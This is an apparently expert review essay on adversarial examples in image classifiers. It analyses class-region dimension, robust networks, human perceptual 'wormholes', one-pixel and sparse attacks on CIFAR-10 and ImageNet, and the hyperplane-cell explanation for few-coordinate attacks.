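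The stated 50 is still close for this ellipsoid, since an exact calculation of the nearest point gives about 52. The error is in the approximation, because a ball with the root mean square radius ignores the short axes, along which a random point extends much farther outside the ellipsoid.

Either way, the distance is too long to explain adversarial examples. Squared distances of 50 and 11 correspond to distances of 7.1 and 3.3, but the usual L∞ limit of 8/255 lets a CIFAR-10 image move by at most 1.74, and the attacks by Shamir's group needed only 0.30 on average.

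The model also gives the wrong distance in the extreme case where a region fills the entire cube. Every image is then inside the region, so the distance should be zero. A ball whose points vary as much as those of the cube has a radius of 16, and for such a ball the formula gives a distance of 22.6 − 16 = 6.6. The error arises because the model places the ball's centre at random, which pushes much of the ball out of the cube.

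In the model, a region's distance from a random point also depends on its size, which matters at least as much as its dimension. A full-dimensional ball of radius 1 is typically 21.6 from a random point, almost as far as a single point would be, while one with a radius above 22.6 typically contains the random point.

### What the noise contributes

Each search stops as soon as the probability passes 0.9, so every sampled image is a noise image plus the change needed to reach that probability. For ordinary networks this change is tiny, so the sample's high dimension may come from the starting noise.

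This can be checked by comparing the measurements with the values expected for pure noise that no network has altered, which neither paper does. A million noise images should have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 130,800 at ImageNet size. The measured values were about 3,060 and above 130,000. (The figure for full-size CLIP images, above 135,000, is slightly higher than a million pure noise images should give, and it isn't clear why.) The neighbour estimates also look similar to those for pure noise. A rough calculation for a million noise images gives about 460 at the small size and 3,400 at the large one, compared with the reported lower bounds of 500 and 3,450.

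An appendix to the 2026 paper supports the suspicion. For ordinary networks, the variances of the sample along its principal axes cluster around 0.1, close to the original noise's variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. The sampled images also have nearly equal power at all spatial frequencies, as white noise does.

The measurement shows that nearly every noise image has a confident example of each class close by, but not how the region is shaped between these examples. The eight corners of a cube are isolated points, yet their participation ratio is 3 because they are spread equally in three directions. Similarly, a region made of thin threads would have a participation ratio near 3,072 if the threads passed close to every noise image.

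If the searches started from photographs, the measured dimension of the same class region would probably drop from thousands to something near that of photographs. A change of only a few tenths is enough to make an ordinary network confidently give a photograph a different label. That change is so small compared with the differences between photographs that the altered images would have almost the same participation ratio as the originals.

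Salvatore's group repeated the search from photographs for the truck class, but they report only the distances, not the dimension, even in the appendices. Across networks, these distances were closely related to the distances from noise and slightly shorter. This answers the objection that distances measured from noise tell us nothing about distances from real images. The group also show that the participation ratio for CIFAR-10 levels off as the sample approaches a million images, so the sample is not too small, though it could still be biased.

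The slices of the 2022 paper are better evidence on this point, because those searches start from training images, and Fort's group found that other starting points made no difference. The dimension estimate also comes from where the searches succeed, so variation among the starting images doesn't affect it. But the slices measure how large a region looks from the starting image, which depends on how far away the region is. Both methods therefore confirm that the regions of ordinary networks are close to almost everything, but neither can show that high dimension is a separate cause of that closeness.

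### Eighteen networks compared

If the hypothesis of Salvatore's group is right, the class regions of robust networks should have fewer dimensions and lie farther from any given image. The group tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard. The average participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for the ordinary network to about 250 for the most robust ones, and the neighbour estimate fell to about 150. The squared distance from a noise image to the end of the search rose from nearly zero to about 600. A set of ImageNet networks, with a threshold of 0.8, showed the same trends.

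Samples from robust networks sometimes looked like their class. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, the samples for horse, dog and deer were recognizable, and those class regions had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Where the ratio was much higher, the samples looked like noise.

The comparison comes close to the record of 75.28% that Bunzel reports. *MeanSparse* (2024) set that record by taking the previous leader, a WideResNet-94-16 with 73.71%, and adding a processing step after training that suppresses small variations in its internal features. Salvatore's 18 networks include a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024 but not the MeanSparse version. At the end of 2020, the top entry on RobustBench stood at 65.87%.

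Besides reporting the correlation, the group suggest that robustness requires lowering the dimension. One of their networks makes this doubtful. Its robust accuracy is 43.21%, more than half of the current record, but its class regions have participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. The ratio for frogs is only slightly lower than in a network with no robustness.

A region's participation ratio can also fall without the region becoming thin in any direction. Making some pure noise images of CIFAR-10 size brighter overall and others darker, typically by 19 of the 255 brightness levels, lowers the participation ratio from 3,072 to about 250 if we ignore the walls of the cube. The images still vary just as much as before in every other direction. The robust networks' samples did change more than this, with a wider range of variances and some directions compressed. But even the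 samples from the most robust networks lacked the many directions in which photographs barely vary.

The fixed threshold of 0.9 may also exaggerate the trend. Robust networks assign lower confidence even to real test images, so a search has to push an image much farther to reach 0.9, which removes more of the original noise. Setting each network's threshold at its typical confidence on real test images would be fairer and would show how much of the difference in dimension remains.

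Even a perfect correlation between dimension and robustness would not establish the cause. Adversarial training directly moves the boundary away from the training images and could lower the measured dimension as a side effect. The networks also differ in design and training data. For example, the network with 43.21% is a ResNet-18, while the ordinary network is a WideResNet-28-10. The group acknowledges that none of the networks was trained to lower the dimension. Training two otherwise identical networks, one with a penalty on the dimension, would be a much stronger test.

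In the 2022 paper, Fort's group found a correlation in the opposite direction. They trained WideResNets of 11 different widths, each from 15 random starts, and tested them on noisy images and on images with 15 common kinds of corruption, such as blur. The networks whose class regions had more dimensions lost less accuracy. Class regions also had more dimensions in wider networks and in networks trained on larger datasets, and fewer in networks trained on randomly shuffled labels.

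Both results can be right, because they concern different kinds of robustness and different estimates of dimension, and the 2022 networks had no adversarial training. But they rule out a general law that fewer dimensions make a network more robust.

Combining networks might help to show whether the dimension of class regions causes adversarial examples. When Fort's group averaged the predictions of several independently trained networks, the class regions of the combination had fewer dimensions. For small combinations, the codimension grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks. If dimension is a cause, a combination should resist attacks better than its members do, and larger combinations should resist them better still. The paper reports no attacks on these combinations.

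Published estimates differ even for photographs. Salvatore's group give the classes of CIFAR-10 a participation ratio of about 10, while Fort's group give 260, with a spread of 30. If 260 were right, the most robust networks would already have reached the dimension of photographs. But the appendix that gives this figure also reports that about 98 directions hold 90% of the variance of a class, which would limit the participation ratio to at most 98/0.9², or about 121. The lower estimate is therefore more credible.

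### Human category regions

For the comparison with people, Salvatore's group take the dimension of cat photographs as the dimension of the human concept of a cat, but people also accept drawings, blurred pictures and photographs with visible noise as cats. If the set of photographs also included every version with noise faint enough for a viewer to overlook, it would extend in all 3,072 directions. Its participation ratio would still be low, since faint noise adds little variance. The neighbour estimate could rise from 20 to several hundred if the sample contained many noisy copies of each photograph, because the nearest neighbours of an image would then mostly be other copies of it.

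A fair comparison would search for the edges of human categories the way an attack searches for a network's. Nobody can compute gradients for a person, so Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used gradients from neural networks instead. They attacked four versions of a ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training, and showed the altered images to 119 people online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, then the viewer had to choose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

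The images had 150,528 colour values, and the changes had a Euclidean length of up to 30. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. People still recognize objects after random changes of length 30, and changes designed for the ordinary network also had hardly any effect on them. But when changes of length 30 were designed for a network adversarially trained with changes of length 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category.

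Gaziv and colleagues could also steer people towards a particular category. With changes of length 30, viewers chose the intended category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. A change of the same length made by blending in a photograph from the intended category had no such effect. Longer viewing times, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference.

People therefore show the same contrast as networks between random changes and chosen ones, though on a much larger scale. A change of length 30 alters each colour value by about 20 brightness levels on average, which is easy to see. It is about 200 times the mean boundary distance of 0.149 that Shamir's group measured for an ImageNet network. People typically needed a change about twice as large as adversarially trained networks needed for the same effect. These figures are upper bounds on the distance to human boundaries, because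 a better guide might find shorter changes.

In one version of the experiment, which resembles the sampling of class regions, Gaziv's group started from uniform noise and changed it by up to 30. Viewers then chose the intended category 70% of the time. They had no option to answer "none of these", and for some categories the images were often unconvincing, so not every such answer means that the viewer saw that category. If we accept the answers, the human category regions come within 30 of many noise images. A large sample of the altered images would have a participation ratio of at least about 50 even if all the changes varied along a single direction, and probably much higher. The ratio for ImageNet photographs is about 20.

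## Changing one pixel: the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments

Fort's group could reach any class from a CIFAR-10 photograph by searching a random slice of about 70 dimensions. Five years earlier, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, had tried slices of only three dimensions by changing a single pixel. The attack succeeded on between 23 and 35% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images that the networks had classified correctly. The 68% success rate in their abstract comes from an altered version of the test set.

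### Slices through an image

Su and colleagues limit the number of pixels that may change but let each chosen pixel take any colour, rather than searching a ball around the image. If one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image may change, its red, green and blue values can vary while the other 3,069 coordinates stay fixed. The reachable images form a three-dimensional slice of pixel space, a cube with sides of length 1. Each image has 1,024 of these slices, one for each pixel, and they meet only at the image itself.

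The paper illustrates the idea with an image of three greyscale pixels, where one-pixel changes lie on three perpendicular lines through a point and two-pixel changes lie on three planes. For a colour image, each line represents a cube. Each additional pixel adds three dimensions to a slice and greatly increases the number of slices. There are about 178 million ways to choose three pixels and 9 trillion ways to choose five.

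A change within one slice can be as long as 1.73, the diagonal of the cube. On CIFAR-10, the successful changes shifted each colour value of the pixel by an average of 123 to 145 of the 255 brightness levels, depending on the network, so their average length was at least 0.84 to 0.98. By comparison, about half of the test images had a boundary within a distance of 0.1 for the newer ordinary network that Paiton's group measured.

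A one-pixel attack can therefore move an image far, but in few directions. If the boundary is flat and 0.1 away from the image, a random three-dimensional slice through the image meets it at a distance of about 3.2, which is outside the cube. But the attacker can choose from 1,024 slices, one for each pixel, and changing a pixel with about twice the typical influence on the score can be enough to cross the boundary.

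### Searching by differential evolution

A CIFAR-10 image has about 17 billion one-pixel variants, too many to try one by one. Su and colleagues search them with differential evolution, a method that repeatedly alters a population of guesses and keeps the better ones. Each guess consists of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its new colour.

The search starts with 400 random guesses. In every round, the program makes a new guess to compare with each old one. It picks three old guesses at random and adds half the difference between two of them to the third. (The paper prints a sum where the standard formula has a difference, presumably by mistake.) The program then applies the new guess's change to the image and reads the network's probabilities. The new guess replaces the old one if it does better.

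The search bases its step size on the differences between guesses, so its steps shrink as the guesses gather around promising pixels and colours. It runs for at most 100 rounds, or about 40,000 evaluations of the network, per attack.

What counts as better depends on the type of attack. A targeted attack is meant to make the network choose a particular wrong class, so the goal is a high probability for that class. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, so it can just lower the probability of the correct one.

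Neither type needs access to the inside of the network, but both need its output probabilities. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2025) distinguishes this setting from a stricter one where the attacker sees only the final label.

As with other attacks, the search can miss a change that works, so the success rates are lower bounds on the share of images whose classification one pixel can change.

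### Two versions of CIFAR-10

Su and colleagues attacked three convolutional networks with test accuracies of 85 to 88%, first on images from the data-science site Kaggle and later on the original CIFAR-10 test set. The table gives the share of images for which changing one pixel could produce a wrong label, and the network's average confidence in that label.

| Network | Kaggle set | Confidence | Kaggle set, random search | Original set | Confidence |
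|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 68.71% | 79.40% | 49.70% | 22.60% | 56.57% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 75.02% | 41.72% | 35.20% | 60.08% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 65.25% | 15.57% | 31.40% | 53.58% |

Kaggle's version of CIFAR-10 has 300,000 images, many of them rotated, clipped, blurred or containing a few bad pixels. Nobody has published the procedure that produced these alterations. Su's group chose this version because its images resemble those found in practice, where the noise is unknown. But an image that already contains bad pixels may be close to a class boundary before the attack begins, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of changing one pixel.

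The Kaggle sample also included images that the networks had misclassified. The paper's wording suggests that the group took the network's own prediction as the starting label. If so, a change that turned a wrong label into the right one would have counted as a success.

Misclassified images alone probably do not explain the high rates. Even if the networks were as accurate on the Kaggle images as their stated accuracies suggest, and every misclassified image counted as a success, one pixel would still have changed the label of 57 to 69% of the correctly classified images. The alterations to the images and the networks' lower confidence on altered images more likely explain most of the difference. The group also modified two of the networks slightly between the experiments.

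The original-set figures are the better guide for several reasons. They cover only correctly classified images, as the definition of an adversarial example requires, and the images have no added noise. They also hold up when calculated in two ways. The direct untargeted attack on 500 images gave the rates in the table. A separate run of targeted attacks on 300 images, where an image counted if any of the nine wrong classes succeeded, gave 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33%. (The Kaggle percentages, by contrast, do not correspond to whole numbers of images out of the stated 500.)

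With 500 images, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the gap between VGG16 and Network in Network is too small to rank them. VGG16 had the lowest rate of the three on the Kaggle set, but the All Convolutional Network had the lowest on the original set, so it is unclear which design is more robust.

A larger experiment supports the lower figures. Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*, ran the same search on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and counted only attacks on correctly classified ones. The attack succeeded on 33% of images with a residual network and 59% with LeNet, a much smaller and older design. The 2017 paper states in one caption that a single pixel is enough for "most of the natural images", but the rates listed beside that caption are 35.20% and 31.40%.

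### ImageNet, random search and more pixels

For ImageNet, Su and colleagues attacked AlexNet, a 2012 network with an accuracy of 57.26%, on 150 images of 227×227 pixels. Changing one pixel changed the label in 16.04% of cases. Given the small sample, the true rate for such images could be about 10 to 22%. AlexNet mislabels more than 40% of ImageNet images without any attack, so the rate would have been far higher if these errors had automatically counted as successes.

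The wrong labels had low confidence, on average 22.91% according to the table and 5.53% according to the text. The paper interprets this as a nearly uniform distribution over the classes. An even split among 1,000 classes would give each class 0.1%, so even the lower figure is about 55 times too high for that interpretation.

The 16% figure isn't enough to conclude that large images resist one-pixel changes better than small ones. The ImageNet images had about 50 times as many pixels as the CIFAR-10 images, but the search was no longer. AlexNet is also a different network, trained on different classes.

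On the Kaggle images, the group compared differential evolution with random search, which gives randomly chosen pixels random colours. Random search changed the classification of up to half of the images, so the group concluded that vulnerable pixels are quite common, at least in two of the three networks.

The estimate of how common successful one-pixel changes are depends on the number of attempts per image, and the paper gives two different numbers. In one place each image gets 100 random changes, and in another both methods use 80,000 evaluations. For 100 random attempts to succeed on an image half of the time, about one in 140 of its possible one-pixel changes must work, compared with about one in 115,000 for 80,000 attempts.

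Allowing more pixels raised the success rate on Kaggle images to 86.53% for three pixels and 86.34% for five. An attacker who may alter five pixels can also make any three-pixel change, so the true rate can't be lower for five on the same images and network. According to the caption, the three-pixel attack was on the All Convolutional Network and the five-pixel attack was on Network in Network, but according to the text, both were on the former. If the text is right, the small drop comes from incomplete search or sampling, whereas if the caption is right, the two figures come from different networks and don't measure the effect of two extra pixels.

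Targeted attacks on the All Convolutional Network succeeded in 19.82% of attempts with one pixel and 40.57% with three. This comparison is the same in the caption and the text. Changing three pixels therefore let the attack reach many more wrong classes per image.

### Which classes change into which

Su and colleagues also counted how often one-pixel changes moved images from each class to each of the others. Images of cats were often reclassified as dogs but hardly ever as cars, and the link between cats and dogs appeared in both versions of CIFAR-10. The counts are direct evidence that the new class depends partly on its similarity to the original.

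The counts were also roughly symmetrical. If many images of class A changed to class B, many of class B usually changed to A. On the original set, however, ships often became airplanes, while the reverse was rare. With the Kaggle images, Network in Network's label often changed from "ship" to another class but rarely from another class to "ship".

The general symmetry is believable, but individual exceptions rest on little data. The targeted attacks on the original set succeeded about 96, 133 and 162 times in 2,700 attempts per network. Across the 90 ordered pairs of classes, that averages between one and two successes per pair, compared with about ten in the Kaggle experiment.

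To explain the exceptions, the 2017 paper suggests that some class regions are long and thin. Images in a thin region would lie near its edge, so an attacker could easily push them out but would struggle to push other images in. This is a conjecture, since the group did not measure the width of any region.

Unequal distances to the boundary explain the same pattern without thin regions. Suppose a flat boundary separates ships from airplanes, with typical ships 0.5 away from it and typical airplanes 2 away. A change that moves an image by 1 towards the boundary turns a typical ship into an airplane but doesn't turn a typical airplane into a ship, even though both regions extend without limit. The exceptions also differed between networks trained on the same photographs, which suggests that they depend on where each network happened to put its boundary.

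The paper also suggests that a vulnerable image may lie near the boundaries of several classes at once. The data confirm this if "near" means one pixel away. On the original set, if changing one pixel could alter an image's classification, it could move the image into 1.4 to 1.8 other classes on average, depending on the network. In one rare case from the Kaggle experiment, the classification of a dog picture could be changed to any of the other nine classes, with about 100% confidence each time.

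A successful one-pixel change shows only that another class's region lies within a Euclidean distance of 1.73 from the image. Different wrong classes may require changes to different pixels.

### Every possible flip

Differential evolution can miss successful changes, and for photographs nobody knows the true boundary between the classes. In *Exploring Adversarial Examples*, Kügler, Distergoft and colleagues (2018) avoided both problems by using a very simple task. They simplified the problem of finding the orientation of surgical instruments in medical images by replacing the instrument with a straight line through the centre of a black-and-white picture. The correct label is 1 if the line's angle is between 0° and 40°, and 0 otherwise.

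The researchers drew lines of different lengths and angles at five image sizes, from 16×16 to 80×80 pixels, and with three angular spacings. For each of the 15 combinations, they trained five small convolutional networks on every image the procedure could produce. All 75 networks classified all their images correctly. The researchers then flipped every pixel of every image, one at a time, which produced about 70 million altered images for the largest set.

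Every network had one-pixel adversarial examples, even though it classified every valid image correctly. This complements the concentric spheres result, where the distance theorem applies only if the network makes at least a few errors on the data itself. Because the lines are symmetrical about the centre, any two valid images differ in at least two pixels, so flipping one pixel of a valid image always produces an invalid one.

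But the vulnerable images all lay near the true boundary, at angles close to 0° or 40°. Since the search was exhaustive, its failure elsewhere proves that no single flip could change those labels. Images near the boundary were probably vulnerable because a network's score has to change sign between one angle and the next there, so it is close to zero, though Kügler and colleagues did not report the scores.

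Most of the flips that changed the network's answer were away from the edges of the lines, where they gave no information about the angle and left the image clear. Their position is harder to explain, because one would expect the most damaging flips to be along the edges, where they might make the angle ambiguous.

The group found that larger images were less vulnerable because they had more redundancy. In an 80×80 picture, each pixel is a smaller share of the image, and more pixels carry information about the same line. This agrees with the lower success rate on ImageNet, although the group only flipped pixels between black and white and used networks with only two convolutional layers.

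If photographs behave like the lines, the images whose classification one pixel can change should be those near the true boundary between two similar classes. The frequent changes between cats and dogs fit this idea, but the dog image that could be reclassified as an airplane or a truck fits it less well.

### How one pixel spreads through a network

A convolutional network processes an image in layers, and each value in a layer depends on a small window of the layer before. With 3×3 windows, a change to one pixel can affect a 3×3 patch after the first layer, 5×5 after the second and 33×33 after the sixteenth, which is larger than a whole CIFAR-10 image. This spread is inevitable in a deep network, so experiments need to measure how strong the effect remains.

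Vargas and Su measured how the change spreads through a network using "propagation maps". They ran a residual network on the original image and the altered one, then subtracted the two sets of internal values at each layer. A layer has many channels, each responding to a different pattern, so they took either the largest or the average difference across the channels at each position. The resulting map shows where the change has reached and how strong it is there.

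In a successful attack, the difference began as a small spot and grew until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's positions. In places it was nearly as large as the largest values the original image produced in that layer. When the pair moved the altered pixel to a position where the attack failed, the difference had almost vanished by the last layer.

How strongly a change spread through the network did not seem to explain whether it succeeded. In one image, a failed change spread at least as strongly as the successful one and lowered the confidence in the correct class from 99% to 52%. In another, a failed change spread in a similar way but lowered the confidence only from 100% to 99%. Across 1,000 trials, the average strength of the resulting difference was nearly the same at every layer for the 318 successes and the 682 failures. The main distinction was that successful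 changes tended to be closer to the centre of the image.

Strong propagation is therefore not enough to change a label. The last step of such a network is linear, so the effect of a change to the final internal values depends on its direction as well as its size. Propagation maps record the size of the difference but not its effect on the lead in score, so they can't be used to distinguish successes from failures.

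In a second experiment, Vargas and Su took each successful change and applied it to a different pixel of the same image:

| Position of the change | LeNet | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| One of the eight neighbouring pixels | 33.1% | 31.3% |
| A random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |

The vulnerability thus extends a little beyond the exact pixel, and the rates are similar even though the networks differ greatly in overall vulnerability. Vargas and Su conclude that the weak points are receptive fields, the areas of the image that affect a given value inside the network, rather than individual pixels or neurons.

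Their data support a weaker claim, because although neighbouring pixels feed into nearly the same windows and should have similar effects, a shift by a single pixel still made two thirds of the changes fail. Comparing otherwise identical networks with small and large windows would test the idea more directly. The researchers also hypothesise that an adversarial pixel distracts the network from the parts of the image that matter, as a magician distracts an audience, but they leave the question open.

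### Few-pixel changes on newer networks

Nearly all one-pixel evidence still comes from convolutional networks. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, reviewed 32 studies from October 2017 to February 2026. They found almost no standardized figures for vision transformers or for the image encoders of models such as CLIP. They warn against treating this gap as evidence that newer designs are safer or weaker, and against comparing success rates across studies that used different images, networks and search budgets. The review gives the 2017 result as up to 68% on CIFAR-10 without mentioning the altered images.

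A stronger attack provides an indirect comparison. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, search for the smallest number of colour values that must change, using the network's gradients. Counting changed values gives a gradient search nothing to follow, because the count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a value moves at all. They therefore replace it with a smooth sum:

δ₁²/(δ₁² + σ) + … + δ_D²/(δ_D² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

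Changing a value by 0.3 adds 0.99 to this sum, while changing it by 0.001 adds only 0.001. After each step, the attack cancels all changes below a threshold. It raises the threshold while the image remains misclassified and lowers it when the image is classified correctly again.

For the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 that Salvatore's group also examined, changing a median of five of the 3,072 colour values was enough to cause a misclassification. Changing at most 24 values was enough for 99.2% of the test images. Only about 5% of the images were already misclassified, and these count as needing no change.

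A random search that used only the network's outputs, not its gradients, succeeded on 99.71% of images with the same limit of 24 values and 2,000 queries.

On ImageNet, the median for an ordinary ResNet-18 was also five values, and 24 values were enough for 82.6% of images. Misclassified images affect these figures more here, because the network's accuracy is only 76.52%. If the 1,000 test images were typical, 24 values were enough for about 77% of the correctly classified images, whose median is probably higher than five.

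Five colour values are spread over two to five pixels, so half of the CIFAR-10 images changed label after a change to at most five pixels, in a network considerably more accurate than those of 2017. Cinà and colleagues don't give a rate for a single pixel, so their results can't show whether the earlier range of 23 to 35% has risen or fallen.

The old and new results are close when an attack changes a few dozen pixels. A 2017 attack by Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, which Su and colleagues cite for comparison, succeeded about 98% of the time on Network in Network and VGG by changing 30 to 33 pixels. Changing 24 colour values, which affects at most 24 pixels, succeeded slightly more often on the WideResNet. The attacks differ too much to rank the networks, but higher accuracy has evidently not removed the weakness.

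The closest evidence for transformers involves much larger changes. *STROKE* (2026) covers parts of ImageNet images with sparse marks and allows up to 10,000 queries per image. At a nominal coverage of 2%, the attack succeeded on 98.4% of images with Swin-B and 99.8% with DeiT-B, both transformers, and on 99.6 to 100% with two convolutional networks. In a 224×224 image, 2% is about 1,000 pixels, nearly as many as in a whole CIFAR-10 image.

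## Twenty hyperplanes and a million cells: why a few coordinates can suffice

Attacks that change a handful of colour values succeed on most images, but this doesn't explain why so few values are enough. The theorem that Shafahi and colleagues proved for such changes needs about 96 of 3,072 coordinates even in its ideal case. In 2019, Shamir, Safran, Ronen and Dunkelman offered another explanation in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, two years before Shamir and a different group proposed the dimpled boundary. The 2019 explanation requires no assumptions about images and concerns only how a classifier divides space and how many coordinates of a point must change to move it from one region to any other.

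### Cells and sign patterns

A set of m hyperplanes cuts n-dimensional space into cells. Each hyperplane has a linear score, sᵢ(x) = aᵢ·x + bᵢ, which is positive on one side and negative on the other, so all the points in a cell share the same pattern of m signs. If n is at least m and the hyperplanes are in general position (no two are parallel, for instance), each of the 2^m possible patterns has its own cell. Twenty hyperplanes therefore make 1,048,576 cells. A classifier can give many cells the same label.

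In the worst case, moving from one cell to another means changing every coordinate, as when one cell holds the points whose coordinates are all below 1 and the other holds those whose coordinates are all above 2. But defining these two cells takes 2n hyperplanes. Shamir's group asked what to expect from a moderate number of hyperplanes in no special arrangement.

Let M be the table of weights, with one row per hyperplane and one column per coordinate. Column j lists how much each of the m scores changes when coordinate j rises by 1. The group proved that if some combination of at most k columns has the signs of the target cell, then changing at most k coordinates is enough to move any point in any other cell into the target cell.

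The proof is short. Write the coefficients of the combination as a list d of n numbers, at most k of which are not zero. Then Md has the target's signs. Moving from x to x + cd turns the scores from s(x) into

s(x) + c·Md.

The first part stays fixed while the second grows with c. Once c is large enough, the second part outweighs the first in every score, so all m signs match those of the target cell. The theorem puts no limit on c.

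Here is a case small enough to check by hand, with three hyperplanes and three coordinates:

| Hyperplane | Score now | Effect of coordinate 1 | Effect of coordinate 2 | Effect of coordinate 3 | Sign needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.3 | +2 | −1 | +1 | + |
| B | +0.4 | +1 | −2 | +3 | − |
| C | −0.2 | +1 | +1 | +2 | + |

No single coordinate can do this, because A and B have to move in opposite directions and every coordinate moves them the same way. But raising both coordinates 1 and 2 by c changes the scores by c, −c and 2c. With c = 0.5, the scores become 0.2, −0.1 and 0.8, as required. If the starting scores were ten times larger, the same two coordinates would still be enough, but they would have to rise by more than 3.3 and 3.7, which is impossible for pixel values between 0 and 1.

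The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a score that already has the right sign can shrink somewhat without changing sign. If only two coordinates of a given image may vary, 20 hyperplanes cut the resulting plane into as many as 211 pieces. The theorem counts only the 40 that extend forever, so a particular image may be able to reach more cells than the theorem guarantees.

### The estimate and its weak step

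Whether a suitable combination exists depends on the weights, which Shamir's group assumes are random, independent, and equally likely to be positive or negative. A single column then has any given sign pattern with probability 1/2^m, so a match becomes likely once n exceeds about 2^m.

Combining two columns gives far more sign patterns than using each column alone. The combinations of columns g and h can be represented as directions around a circle. In one full turn, each of the m scores changes sign exactly twice, which divides the circle into 2m arcs, each with a different sign pattern.

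For k columns the number of patterns is

2 × [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, k−1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, trace this result to the 19th-century mathematician Schläfli. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that amounts to adding one hyperplane at a time. Each existing pattern gains one more sign. Both signs are possible if some combination with that pattern makes the new score exactly zero, and such combinations have one degree of freedom fewer. The count for m + 1 hyperplanes and k columns is therefore the count for m and k plus the count for m and k − 1.

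The group approximate the number of patterns by m^(k−1) and the number of ways to choose k columns by n^k. If different choices covered patterns independently of one another, k coordinates should suffice when n exceeds about

2^(m/k) / m^((k−1)/k).

For 20 hyperplanes this gives:

| Coordinates changed (k) | Patterns per choice of columns | Estimated n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 40 | 229 |
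| 3 | 382 | 14 |

Allowing a second coordinate lowers the required dimension from a million to a few hundred, fewer than the 784 dimensions of an MNIST digit.

The independence assumption is the step that isn't rigorous, as the group acknowledge. They tested it with a random matrix of 20 rows and 250 columns. Its 31,125 pairs of columns, at 40 patterns each, would cover about 70% of all patterns if they were independent, but they covered about 35%. The group still call the estimate an excellent approximation, and report that coverage rises rapidly towards 100% as n grows beyond 250.

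They attribute the shortfall to pairs with a column in common, which share the two patterns that this column produces alone. That overlap is too small to explain the shortfall, since it would lower the coverage only to about 66%. Such pairs can also share patterns close to those two. If we start from column g and add or subtract a little of another column, the first sign to flip is one of only 20, so the 249 possible partners lead to at most 20 different patterns at this first step.

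The formula also drops constants. They cancel for k = 2 but matter for k = 3, where fourteen columns contain 364 triples, which can cover at most 13% of the patterns. Covering them all takes at least 27 columns. For k = 4 the formula gives n = 3.4, fewer coordinates than the attack is supposed to change. The formula is a rough guide to how fast the required dimension falls, not a threshold.

Xu, Ohzeki and Kabashima (2025) studied the same mathematical question for a different purpose in *Storage capacity of perceptron with variable selection*. They asked how many randomly labelled points a perceptron, which is a linear classifier, can classify correctly using only some of its n input variables. Their points correspond to the hyperplanes here, and the variables used correspond to the coordinates an attacker changes. For large n, randomly chosen variables suffice only if there are fewer than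 two points per chosen variable. Choosing the best variables can raise this limit.

Choosing the coordinates also helps with 20 hyperplanes. Ten coordinates picked at random reach exactly half of the sign patterns, whereas the best two out of 250 reach a third. But Xu and colleagues let the number of selected variables grow in proportion to n, and they use the replica method from statistical physics, which is not rigorous either. Their result therefore doesn't supply the missing proof for two or three coordinates.

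### From hyperplanes to networks

A modern network contains thousands of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero, and each unit adds a bend to the boundaries. With so many hyperplanes, the estimated number of coordinates would no longer be small. Shamir's group therefore uses a second argument for networks, which depends only on the number of classes.

Suppose a network with ten classes labels an image x "7" and an image y "3". The attack turns x into a "3" as follows:

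1. Draw a straight line from x to y in pixel space and record the ten class scores along it. Because the network is piecewise linear, the scores trace a path made of straight segments.
2. Go back to x, choose ten coordinates and freeze all the others. In the current linear piece, a 10×10 matrix describes how the ten coordinates affect the ten scores. If the matrix has an inverse, there is exactly one way to move the coordinates so that the scores follow the path.
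3. Keep moving until the path bends or the image enters another linear piece. Then work out the new direction and continue until the scores equal those of y.

The altered image has the same ten scores as y, so the network labels it "3". However, it differs from x in at most ten coordinates and need not look anything like y. The attack may take thousands of steps, but every step uses the same coordinates, so the L0 size of the total change never exceeds ten. Reusing coordinates does not limit the Euclidean length of the change in this way, so the argument does not carry over to L2.

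For a purely linear classifier, the whole procedure is a single step that solves ten equations in ten unknowns.

The argument depends on the matrix having an inverse in every linear piece along the way. The group argue that a random matrix of real numbers has an inverse with probability 1, and that a tiny adjustment repairs any exception. This is less convincing for ReLU networks, because if fewer than ten units of some layer are active in a linear piece, the ten coordinates cannot move the ten scores independently, whatever the weights are. A slight change to the weights does not switch inactive units on, so these degenerate pieces can fill solid regions of pixel space. The group's networks may rarely enter such pieces, but the probability argument doesn't rule them out.

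The attack can get stuck even when the matrices are invertible, because the new matrix may send it straight back as soon as it crosses into a new linear piece. The group solve this by allowing an eleventh coordinate. Ten scores can't determine eleven coordinates, so the possible destinations form a line, part of which lies on the far side of the crossing.

A second problem is that the attack can take infinitely many ever-shorter steps towards a point partway along the path and never get past it. In the experiments, choosing randomly along the line of destinations got around such points, but the group have not proved that this always works and list it as an open question.

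### Eleven pixels on MNIST

The group tested the method on a small MNIST network with one hidden layer of 256 units and a test accuracy of 95.72%. They chose the 11 pixels that vary most across the training images. By changing only these pixels, in a different way for each target, they made the network classify a 7 as each of the other nine digits. In the case they report in detail, the target was a 3, and all ten of the altered 7's scores matched those of the 3 to two decimal places.

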